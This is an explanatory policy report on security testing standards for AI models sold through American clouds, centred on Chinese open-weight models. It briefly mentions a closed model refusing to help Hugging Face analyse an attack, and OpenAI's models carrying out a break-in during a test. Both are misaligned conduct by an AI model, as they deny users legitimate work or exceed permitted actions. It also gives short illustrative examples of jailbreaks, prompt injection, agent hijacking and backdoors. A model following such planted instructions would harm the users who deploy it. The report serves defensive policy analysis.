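# Minimum security standards for AI models distributed on American cloud infrastructure

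## How AI models reach users through American clouds

A proposed minimum security standard for hosted AI models would set requirements that cloud companies must meet when they offer other organisations' models to their customers. Few businesses train an AI model or own the machines to run a large one. Most buy access from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or a smaller cloud company, whose catalogues include models from American laboratories and a growing number from China. What the standard could sensibly require depends on who has a copy of the model, whose machines run it, and who could stop it.

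### Weights, developers and hosts

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, or train it further to change how it behaves, including which requests it refuses.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* explains that outsiders therefore cannot look inside these closed models or run them on their own machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. The programmer Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, more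 than a typical laptop can store.

A model's developer is the organisation that trained it. A host is a company that runs, sells or distributes the model for others on infrastructure the company controls. OpenAI is both when it serves its own models through ChatGPT, but on the big clouds the developer and host are usually different organisations. For example, the chip maker NVIDIA offers K3 for trial use with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. A host in that position knows what the developer chose to publish and whatever it finds in its own tests.

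Companies can host an open-weight model without a contract with its developer, but Moonshot AI's licence for K3 is an exception. It requires any company selling K3 as a service to sign a separate agreement first if the company and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds that threshold, according to Graham and Xu in *Kimi’s Tightrope*. In August 2026, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of the revenue from K3 services, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The next month, 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, a brief item for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that revenue sharing had begun with K3's arrival on Amazon's cloud.

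### Five routes from developer to user

Managed access requires the least work from the customer. The host keeps the weights and runs the model on its own machines, while the customer's software sends requests over the internet and pays by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this service as Bedrock. Bedrock offers closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). It also offers open-weight models. The six in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) all came from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Kimi K3 joined them on 18 September, with the same access controls, encryption and auditing as the proprietary models, according to Báo Mới's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3*.

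Under managed access, the model runs on the host's machines, so requests have to go there. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) describes logs of model use that Bedrock can deliver to the customer's own storage, which lets the customer keep a record too. The developer's contract with the host determines what data, if any, the developer sees. Reuters reported that data access was one of the unsettled points in Moonshot's talks with the American clouds.

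The host can withdraw a managed model at any time its contracts allow. The developer of a closed model can also cut off access, and a government can order the developer to do so. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most of the world lost access for about three weeks, according to the National Law Review. The US government has no comparable way to cut off access to weights that people have already downloaded.

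A customer can instead choose a model from a cloud provider's catalogue and deploy it, which creates an address in the customer's account for sending requests to the model. A second company may run the model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that by 30 July Microsoft's catalogue, Foundry, was offering K3 through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. When the successor model K3.1 Pro arrived in November, Microsoft (2026) said that Fireworks provides the infrastructure that runs the model, while Microsoft handles deployment and governance. The customer enables Fireworks on its Microsoft subscription, deploys the model, and chooses which of the two companies manages its sessions. An enterprise that wants to know who tested the model therefore has three companies to ask: Microsoft, Fireworks and Moonshot.

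Renting processors gives the customer more control and more work. The cloud company supplies the hardware and some tools, and the customer installs whatever model it wants. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* describes two ways to install K3 on Amazon's machines. Requests to the model go to software that the customer runs, so the cloud company doesn't ordinarily need to read them. The cloud company can end the rental, but the customer can install the same weights somewhere else.

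Customers who rent cloud machines and install a model themselves don't need the cloud company to approve it first. This mattered in August 2026. *AWS Deployment Reference* (2026), a survey of 81 open models, found that Bedrock's managed catalogue then carried only the previous generation of five leading Chinese model families. Bedrock's feature for importing a customer's own model files did not accept the design of any of the five newest models. Customers could still run K3 in Amazon's cloud that month by renting machines and installing it, but probably few did, since analysts told Reuters that the computing costs put a model of this size out of reach for most customers.

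A repository such as Hugging Face stores model files for download. Anyone who downloads a copy can run it on their own or rented hardware, and only those systems handle the requests. The repository can remove the files to prevent new downloads, but existing copies remain usable. The House Homeland Security Committee, which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's China committee, warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Something close to this is already common. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes that Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own proprietary model. Programmers who use that model may not know it is derived from a Chinese one.

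Last, a router forwards a customer's request to a host that runs the chosen model. The router holds no weights, but both it and the host, which may be in another country, handle the request. The best-known American router is OpenRouter. According to Uren, 60 per cent of the tokens in American requests through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure covers only one router's customers, and OpenRouter is popular with start-ups, so it is not a reliable guide to American business as a whole. The figure also excludes everyone who runs an open-weight model privately, and Uren reports the House committees' warning that router data could therefore "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

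| Route | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access (Amazon Bedrock) | The host; for a closed model, the developer as well | The host; the developer only if its contract with the host allows | The host; for a closed model, the developer as well |
| Catalogue entry that the customer deploys (K3.1 Pro on Microsoft Foundry) | The company that runs the model, here Fireworks | The systems of the catalogue's owner and of the company that runs the model | Either company; the customer can delete its own deployment |
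| Rented processors (K3 installed on Amazon's machines) | The customer, on the host's hardware | The customer; ordinarily not the host | The customer; the host can end the rental, but the customer can reinstall elsewhere |
| Repository (Hugging Face) | The repository and everyone who has downloaded a copy | Whoever runs the copy | Each holder, for its own copy; the repository can only stop new downloads |
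| Router (OpenRouter) | The host behind the router | The router and that host | The router can stop forwarding; the host can stop serving |

Running a Chinese model on American machines removes some dangers. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the argument that no data flows to China and nobody there can tamper with the service. Remler responds that a model's behavior comes with its weights wherever it runs, so a model that is easy to trick remains so on an American server.

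### Jailbreaks, prompt injection, agent hijacking and backdoors

A jailbreak is an attack in which a user writes an input that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to take over a stranger's webcam, but give working instructions when the user asks for the same steps as dialogue in a thriller.

In prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them. For example, a job applicant might add white text to a CV telling any AI system to rank this candidate first. A recruiter who asks a model to sort the applications would not notice the hidden text.

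Agent hijacking is prompt injection against an agent, which is a model with access to tools such as a mailbox or a program that runs code. For example, an assistant might open an email with hidden instructions to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, and then send them.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A coding model might write secure login pages unless the request names a certain defence contractor, and then leave a hole that an intruder can use. Testers who do not know the trigger can run thousands of ordinary checks without activating the backdoor.

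### Three aims behind the word "security"

People who call for "secure" models can mean different things. One aim is to protect the customer from the model. This includes protection against prompt injection, agent hijacking and backdoors, because they harm the business that deployed the model through lost data or faulty code.

Another aim is to protect the public from people who misuse the model, for instance to write attack software. Jailbreaks matter mainly because they make such misuse possible. A host can monitor only its own customers for misuse, and anyone who has the weights of an open model can run it elsewhere. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from a recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

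The remaining aim, protecting the weights from theft, mainly concerns closed models. The American government treated such weights as sensitive technology in a January 2025 rule that required export licences for those of advanced closed models. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but the text is still in the federal regulations, according to the National Law Review. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, but a customer still needs to know that nobody has altered the copy it received.

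A model that meets one of these aims may not meet the others. A model that refuses every dangerous question may still follow an instruction hidden in an email, and perfectly guarded weights may contain a backdoor. A standard therefore has to state which aim each requirement serves.

### The CNAS proposal

*Red Lines*, published in June 2026, states the idea most directly in the third of its six recommendations. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the proposal is Remler's own. He wants the Commerce Department to work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and with industry to establish security testing guidelines for US-based entities that "host, distribute, or provide managed access to AI models developed by foreign adversary entities". "Foreign adversary" is a legal category that includes China and Russia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce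 Department's standards body, would draft the guidelines.

Remler lists what the testing should look for: susceptibility to jailbreaking and prompt injection, ideological bias, backdoors, and weak guardrails against misuse, "among other areas". The guidelines would include public disclosure of the test results and the host's assurance practices before the host offers the model. Business customers and government buyers could then compare providers, which he expects would push providers to improve protection. Of the three aims, the list covers protecting the customer and the public. It omits theft of weights, which makes sense because the proposal mostly concerns open-weight models. Ideological bias doesn't fit neatly under any of the three aims, because it concerns what a model tells people about subjects such as Taiwan, and a slanted model isn't necessarily insecure in the usual sense.

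In the executive summary, the same recommendation concerns "best practices" for cloud service providers and models from "untrusted third parties". That phrase could include an obscure American start-up, which the fuller version excludes. Whether a standard should cover only foreign models has since become a separate dispute. The fuller version is broader in another respect, because "distribute" plausibly includes a download repository. Neither version makes clear whether it covers routers or rented processors, where the customer supplies the model.

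Remler also argues that guidelines would benefit hosts by coordinating them, presumably because a provider that tests alone bears the cost and delay while its rivals list the model immediately. He writes that customers would lose far more trust in a host that became a conduit for espionage or sabotage than in one that offered fewer models. He may well be right, but the recommendation includes no estimate of either effect.

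These would be guidelines, and NIST has no power to make them binding. Remler acknowledges this in a follow-up essay in Just Security, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. He also broadens the idea to testing standards that any model, American or foreign, open or closed, could pass or fail.

The proposal arose in 2026 because Chinese open-weight models had become good and cheap enough for American companies to build on, and it became actively disputed when Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after *Red Lines*. The company launched K3 on its own service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It cost $15 per million tokens of output, against $50 for Fable (Fortune, 2026). A British government test placed its hacking skills far behind those of the leading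 models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Still, by November the chairmen of the two House committees were calling for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported.

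## What cloud providers' own policies already require

Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have rules for the models in their catalogues, and a baseline standard would have to build on them or replace them. Acceptable use policies list what customers may not do with a model. Catalogue terms set out who sells another developer's model and who has tested it. Frontier safety frameworks commit a company to extra precautions once one of its own models becomes dangerously capable. Most of these duties apply to customers, and the most specific commitments cover only the cloud companies' own models.

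### What customers may not do

AWS (2025) applies its Responsible AI Policy to every AI service it provides, "including third-party models", so a customer using Kimi K3 on Bedrock must follow the same rules as one using Amazon's own models. The policy bans deception, unlawful tracking and harm to minors, among other things, and customers may not "intentionally circumvent safety filters". It doesn't mention cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, and its only clause on weapons bans using a model "to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control". However, AWS's general acceptable use policy also applies, and it bans breaking into other people's networks and devices. The Responsible AI Policy's ban on harming people would presumably also cover someone seeking help with a nerve agent.

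Microsoft is more specific about hacking. The 2025 version of its code of conduct for business customers prohibits content that supports "unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns that cause technical harms". Its examples include delivering malicious programs and running the servers that control infected machines. The words "unlawful" and "active" seem to leave room for security researchers who write an attack to test their own systems. The code does not name biological or chemical weapons either. A customer who tried to make one would breach the general ban on uses that can "inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society".

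Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, revised in December 2024, bans producing malware or phishing messages and bypassing safety filters. It also bans instructions for making illegal or regulated substances. That ban would cover many chemical and biological agents, though it does not mention weapons.

Bans this broad let a provider cut off almost any abuser. They are less useful to someone drafting a standard, because they don't specify which help is acceptable and which is dangerous. A virologist and a terrorist might ask the same question about growing a virus, and a host can't determine from these policies whether the model should answer it.

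Microsoft's code also requires customers to detect fraudulent users, put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs, and test those applications continuously. Customers who build agents must monitor them and be able to intervene, especially before an irreversible action. A company whose email assistant follows a hidden instruction would therefore have trouble blaming Microsoft under this code.

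Some developers add their own rules. Microsoft sells xAI's Grok models subject to xAI's acceptable use policy and gives xAI the right to enforce it. On Bedrock, Anthropic itself sells its Claude models. The contract in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers to follow Anthropic's usage policy and cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity. AWS warns customers to check such policies before they build anything, since some developers restrict uses such as surveillance or predictive policing.

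Chinese open-weight models can come with much less detailed terms of use. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, and the additional terms for them consist mainly of links to Alibaba's licences on Hugging Face. On Microsoft's page for the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the entry for the developer's acceptable use policy reads "The provider has not supplied this information". In such cases, most restrictions on use have to come from the host's own policy.

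### Thresholds that cover only the provider's own models

The frontier frameworks define dangerous capabilities far more precisely. Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, a model crosses the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it could enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the hacking threshold if it would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. In both cases, the model must provide materially more help than other public tools and research. Amazon committed not to deploy a model past a threshold without appropriate safeguards.

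Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also cover these weapons and offensive hacking. All three frameworks grew out of voluntary commitments that AI companies made as developers around the Seoul summit of May 2024. Amazon's framework is for models that Amazon develops, and the 2025 versions of the other two also focus on the company's own models. None of them commits the company to measure every outside model in its catalogue against the same thresholds, so Amazon could list a Chinese model that exceeded Amazon's thresholds without breaking its framework.

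A host could run at least some of these measurements. Microsoft already publishes a safety leaderboard that scores catalogue models on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A higher score means the model contains more potentially hazardous knowledge, though it may still refuse requests for it. Microsoft offers the scores to help customers choose a model, not as a rule about which models it will sell.

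### Who has tested a hosted model

Microsoft divides its catalogue of more than 1,900 models into two groups. It hosts and sells the first under its own product terms and says it has evaluated these models against its Responsible AI standards. Outside companies and researchers provide the rest, which make up the vast majority, and typically validate those models themselves.

This division does not depend on a developer's nationality. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* lists Anthropic's models among those that "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", together with open models from Hugging Face and Fireworks AI. Microsoft directly sells several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Microsoft, 2026) and, since December 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (Savage, 2025). A customer relying only on these labels would conclude that Microsoft had checked DeepSeek more carefully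 than Claude.

Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) describes "a variety of security investigations" that the company carries out on key models before hosting them. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that these include searches for backdoors and signs of tampering, and that Microsoft does not claim to eliminate all risk. These scans inspect a model's files but don't test how it behaves, so a model can pass them and still answer every dangerous question. Microsoft advises treating a model like any third-party software library and deciding how far to trust whoever built it.

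AWS promises less in its catalogue terms. The entry for Qwen names Alibaba as the developer, classes the models as third-party content and makes no claim about testing. A post on AWS's security blog says the models on Bedrock are "inherently designed with safety mechanisms to prevent harmful outputs", which overstates the safety of some of them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that one DeepSeek model complied with every test request for help with hacking and online scams, as Remler recounts in Just Security.

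According to Google's 2025 documentation for Model Garden, its model catalogue, the company scanned the files of models from featured partners to confirm that they were authentic. For models from Hugging Face, it relied on that repository's own scans. It blocked files marked unsafe but let customers deploy those marked suspicious. Hugging Face lets users publish without prior approval and scans uploads for malware, leaked passwords and file formats that can run hidden code. These scans don't test how a model responds to users.

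### Microsoft's tests of DeepSeek

Remler thinks that hosts have rarely tested Chinese models, or at least have rarely said so publicly. In the August 2026 essay, he claimed that Microsoft's announcement of DeepSeek-R1 "remains the only instance" in which a major provider publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, and that Amazon and Google had never made a similar claim. He also argued that Microsoft had since narrowed its position, because in its documentation it now describes models it doesn't sell directly as unevaluated and makes customers responsible for evaluating risk and safety. The essay includes no reply from any of the three companies.

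Microsoft's January 2025 announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, told customers that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft did not describe the attacks or give any results.

It was not the only such claim. In *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, Moneypenny (2025) announced that an updated version of R1 had also undergone Microsoft's safety evaluations. She added that researchers had found that it scored lower than other models on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, about level with the original R1. Remler could reasonably count the update as the same model, but not DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out that December. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that Microsoft and outside researchers found the model "less aligned than other models",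 with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

Remler quotes the documentation accurately but draws too broad a conclusion from it. Many Chinese open-weight models reach Microsoft's customers through outside companies, and Microsoft's warning that it hasn't evaluated models applies to those. But Microsoft claims in the same note that it has evaluated the Chinese models it sells itself. It asks customers to run their own evaluations in either case, so this advice doesn't show that Microsoft skipped its own.

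Remler's broader complaint about transparency still holds after these corrections. The specific claims all come from one provider and concern one Chinese developer, and they have not become steadily more informative. The main description of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Microsoft's site repeats the developer's boast that its most powerful mode is "the best open-source model available today", but gives no safety results. Customers have only Microsoft's general statement that it evaluates what it sells. The terms for Qwen on Amazon's and Google's platforms are consistent with his account, though it is hard to prove that a company has never said something.

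The V3.2 case also shows that Microsoft's evaluation has either a low pass mark or none. Microsoft found the model worse than others at resisting jailbreaks, said so on the product page, recommended a content filter, and sold the model. That may be sensible for a customer who wants to summarise invoices, but it means that a requirement to test models, without a requirement to act on the results, would change little at Microsoft.

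### Filters, monitoring and removal

Microsoft turns on a text filter by default for language models that customers pay for by the token. The categories it names are hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so it is not mainly a defence against malware or weapons advice. Customers can turn the filter off when they deploy the model or later. They can also lose it by accident, because Microsoft doesn't apply it to requests sent outside the standard programming interface unless customers set it up separately.

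Amazon puts more emphasis on detecting abuse after the fact, and its practice changed during 2026. In April, AWS's *Abuse detection* described an automated system in which no human reviewed what customers sent or received. By October, the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* set out different rules for different models. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps traffic for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. Some large customers are exempt from storage until the end of 2026.

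That list includes no Chinese models, and AWS expressly excludes OpenAI's open-weight models. AWS may still run its automated classifiers on these models, but someone planning to misuse a model on Bedrock would apparently leave less of a record with Kimi K3 than with Fable 5. There is a case for this, since the closed models on the list are among the most capable, and anyone AWS caught misusing K3 could switch to another copy. Still, the models with the weakest built-in refusals can get the lightest monitoring.

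The following comparison includes Hugging Face because many hosted models start there. For Google and Hugging Face it reflects their practice as of 2025.

| Provider | Default filters | Abuse monitoring | Checks before listing | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Customers add their own text filters; AWS may block apparent child abuse images | Automated; AWS also stores traffic for certain closed models | Terms for Qwen make no claim of testing | A customer can lose access for breaking the rules or not answering AWS's questions |
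| Microsoft Foundry | On for pay-per-token language models; customers can switch them off | Microsoft's code also requires customers to detect misuse in their own applications | Evaluation of models Microsoft sells; security checks of key models | A customer who breaks the code can lose access at Microsoft's discretion; Microsoft retires older models |
| Google Model Garden | Adjustable filters on Google's own Gemini models; optional screening for others | Automated for Gemini, with possible human review | File scans, partly by Hugging Face | A customer can lose access for breaking Google's policies |
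| Hugging Face | None on a downloaded copy | Scans and user reports cover the repository, not use of downloads | No approval before publication; automatic file scans | The repository can remove files that break its content rules |

At the three clouds, these rules mostly concern removing customers. Microsoft describes how it withdraws models, but the reason it gives is the release of a newer version. None of the policies described here commits a cloud company to withdraw a model because it failed a security test. The companies could do so, but customers cannot know in advance what would lead them to.

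### The same model by three routes

The safeguards on DeepSeek-V3.2 depend heavily on how a customer gets it. If a customer buys managed access from Microsoft, Microsoft's product terms and code of conduct apply, the default filter is on, and the product page warns about the model's weak safety scores. Microsoft also promises that the model runs inside the customer's own boundary on Azure and that the model's developer has no access.

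The customer could instead deploy the same model through Fireworks. Microsoft listed V3.2 among the models available when it opened that service. Under the transparency note, a model from Fireworks is a "Non-Microsoft Product" that Microsoft hasn't evaluated, even though Microsoft has published an unfavourable evaluation of the same model elsewhere in its catalogue. The code of conduct still applies, because Microsoft makes customers responsible for following it whichever catalogue model they use. Customers can also import a version they have trained further. If that training removed the model's refusals, a test of the original would be poor evidence of how the imported version behaves on Azure.

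When a customer downloads a model's weights and installs them on an ordinary rented Azure machine, Microsoft is supplying a computer, not an AI service, so its AI code of conduct probably no longer applies. Its general acceptable use policy, which forbids using Azure to attack other systems, still applies, as does the developer's licence. Microsoft does not have to evaluate the model, and there is no filter unless the customer adds one. Amazon's AI policy probably doesn't cover models that customers install themselves either, since it refers to third-party models "that we provide".

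The model is equally easy to jailbreak through any of these access routes, but a standard that applied only to managed access would cover only the route that already has the most protection.

### What Kimi K3's licence changes

The July 2025 licence for K3's predecessor, K2, which Willison quotes, required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". For K3, Moonshot replaced this rule with the separate agreement it demands from large companies selling the model as a service. This condition would not ordinarily affect someone who installs K3 for their own use.

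This could be one reason K3 reached Microsoft's customers by a different route from earlier Kimi models. Microsoft had K2 Thinking and three later K2 models on its own price list in September 2026, whereas K3 arrived through Fireworks. Under its own categories, Microsoft therefore claims to have evaluated the older Kimi models, which it sells directly, but makes no such claim about K3, which is newer and more capable.

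When Remler wrote his essay, no major American cloud sold K3 as a managed service. He warned that doing so would require a deal with Moonshot "on terms that customers might never see". Amazon added K3 to Bedrock a month later. etnet's *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026) reported the deal without giving Moonshot's percentage of the revenue. Smaller companies have similar arrangements. Outlook Business' *China’s Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* mentions one with the Chinese IT firm Chinasoft, which did not disclose the details.

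A contract of this kind could help security by letting a host demand records of how the developer trained the model, or prompt notice of any flaw the developer discovers. Such records would be useful for K3. *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) reported Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot had secretly passed users' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own and probably trained on them. Moonshot had not publicly responded at that point. But a revenue-sharing deal might include confidentiality terms that hinder the publication of test results, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

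### How far a baseline would go beyond current practice

Some requirements would mostly formalize what hosts already do. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can already cut off customers who misuse a model, and a baseline would only have to make the bans on weapons and cyberattacks explicit. File scanning is also common, though uneven. Microsoft keeps hosted models separate from their developers, and it published an unflattering result about DeepSeek-V3.2 and kept selling the model. If every host had to disclose such results, Amazon and Google would have to do what Microsoft has done at least once.

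Testing every hosted model before listing it would be new. Microsoft claims to evaluate only the models it sells directly, and a rule covering the rest could affect well over a thousand entries, many of them small models that pose little danger. Fully testing each one would delay listings in a part of the catalogue that Microsoft advertises for its "rapid availability". A pass mark and a duty to withdraw models that fail would also be new. So would applying the thresholds in the hosts' own frontier frameworks to other companies' models, although the hosts have the staff to test against those thresholds.

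Other requirements would conflict with promises that providers have made to customers. Requiring providers to keep records of requests would conflict with the zero-retention terms that AWS gives some businesses. Preventing customers from disabling filters would remove an option that Microsoft offers and that hospitals or security firms may need for legitimate work. Independent testing faces a smaller obstacle. Microsoft's code lets customers produce forbidden content to evaluate its services or train safety systems. AWS's AI policy forbids circumventing safety filters and has no such exception, so a researcher who tries to jailbreak a model on Bedrock to test its defenses could be breaking the rules.

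## Deciding which models and which hosts are covered

Running the same tests on every model in a cloud catalogue would waste much of the effort, so the drafters of a standard have to decide which models it covers. They also have to decide which companies it binds and what happens when someone retrains and renames a covered model.

### Covering models by the developer's country

Remler limited his June 2026 proposal to foreign adversaries' models, citing Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", and rules from 2023 give the authorities access to AI developers' training data and weights. If Beijing told Moonshot to plant a backdoor in its next model, Moonshot would have no legal basis to refuse, whereas an American company could challenge a similar order in court.

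In June 2024, the Commerce Department prohibited the products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. As Remler recounts in Just Security, the department objected that Russian law compelled Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services, an objection that applied however well the software worked. The comparison with Kimi K3 is useful but inexact, because antivirus software takes constant updates from its maker, who could use one against a customer at any time. A copy of Kimi K3 on Amazon's machines doesn't need updates from Moonshot, so any sabotage would have to be in the weights when Amazon obtained them or arrive with a later version.

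If tests could reliably find sabotage, a host could test every model and ignore nationality. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee doubt that tests are this reliable, and warn that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren calls the report's account of the risks "a bit handwavy" and replies that any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect. He is right about accidental flaws, but a backdoor is deliberate, and a government that can give orders to a developer has the means to plant one and perhaps a reason. That justifies extra caution about backdoors in Chinese models, but it isn't a reason to test only Chinese models for jailbreaks.

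Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) makes the opposing case, arguing that rules that work for American models should be good enough for Chinese ones. It calls the claim that Chinese open models are too risky, but American ones are not, "a smokescreen for protectionism". One of its examples is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test. A closed American model refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because it mistook the request for hacking, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). A hosting standard would not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI was testing its own models, but an origin test would have covered GLM 5.2 and exempted OpenAI's models.

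Both sides of the argument over restricting open-weight models have money at stake. In July, 179 AI companies signed a letter opposing restrictions, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon later joined them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that many backers have a business interest in open models, and that Microsoft and Google sell access to them. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices.

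An origin test also needs a definition of a Chinese developer. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips applies to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. That definition is easy to apply to Moonshot or Alibaba. But if an American company built a model on top of Kimi, the new model would count as American under the same definition.

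### Covering every model, or only capable ones

By August, Remler had come to favour a universal rule. A host would not need to find out who made a model before testing it, so a renamed Chinese model would get the same test as any other. Buyers could compare American and Chinese models on one scale. Remler warns that a ban without evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies. Under a universal rule, if the government later restricted a model that had failed, it could point to published results.

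His version is not entirely neutral, because one of the properties he would measure is "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and few American models would fail on that. Drafters who want other governments to trust the results might do better to publish measurements of ideology separately and not count them toward the pass mark.

A universal rule would also create a lot of work. In *Red Lines*, Remler recommends rapid government assessments, but even for these his minimum is major releases from seven Chinese developers, a tiny part of what the clouds offer.

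A capability threshold would reduce the number of tests. *Regulate, Don't Ban* endorses Anthropic's call for "safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Under this proposal, testers would look for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and biological weapons, and for the risk that a model escapes human control. The best argument for this scope is that a model bad at hacking can't help much with a cyberattack, whoever made it.

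It is difficult to identify the capable models without fully testing every model. The January 2025 export rule on closed weights used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for capability. It covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, a level that the Commerce Department believed no model had yet reached, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). Developers can calculate this number from their own records, but hosts can't easily check it for a model they didn't train. A dangerous model could also stay below the threshold if its developer used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, because this takes less computation than building a comparable model independently. Remler argues that Chinese developers close the gap with American models partly in this way.

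A short screening test would probably work better. The host could ask each new model a small set of questions about hacking and biology, and fully evaluate those that scored above a set threshold. Microsoft already does something similar for part of its catalogue with its leaderboard of hazardous knowledge. The threshold would need frequent revision. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

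However, a capability threshold does little to protect customers from agent hijacking. An attacker who hijacks a small model that sorts invoices can steal the invoices even if the model can't help write malware.

A standard should probably set a separate scope for each requirement. Prompt injection tests make sense for any model that customers connect to tools, while misuse tests can wait until a model exceeds the screening level. Developers' nationality would matter only for the extra checks on backdoors. This standard would take longer to write, but hosts would not have to run a bioweapons evaluation on a small translation model just because its developer is in China.

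The House committees have also suggested setting the scope by use. OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model* reported that their letter to DoorDash called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". A power company would then face stricter rules than a clothes shop. Setting the scope by use could work for rules that bind the power company, but a host often doesn't know what its customers are building. Uses also change, and Remler warns that code written for a start-up may later reach a defence contractor.

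### Which hosts could meet the requirements

Remler's August essay in Just Security lists cloud providers, coding platforms, business software companies and the makers of agent harnesses (the software through which models use tools) among the primary targets for the standards. Many of these companies buy access to a model from someone else, so they may be unable to inspect its files or withdraw it from other customers. A workable standard would assign each duty to a company that can carry it out.

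Under managed access, the host can test the model before listing it, filter requests and stop the service, so there is little reason to exempt the host from any requirement. When a customer deploys K3 from Microsoft's catalogue and Fireworks runs it, Microsoft and Fireworks share these powers, and each could assume the other had tested the model. The standard could make the catalogue's owner responsible by default, since the customer bought the model there, and let the owner rely on tests published by the company that runs the model.

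A company that rents out processors ordinarily can't see which model a customer has installed. To enforce a model standard, it would have to inspect its customers' machines, which hospitals and banks would be right to resist. It can, however, check who the customer is. The November chip rule already calls for exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres screen their customers for Chinese ownership, but it doesn't regulate which models those customers run. A hosting standard should probably also be limited to screening customers.

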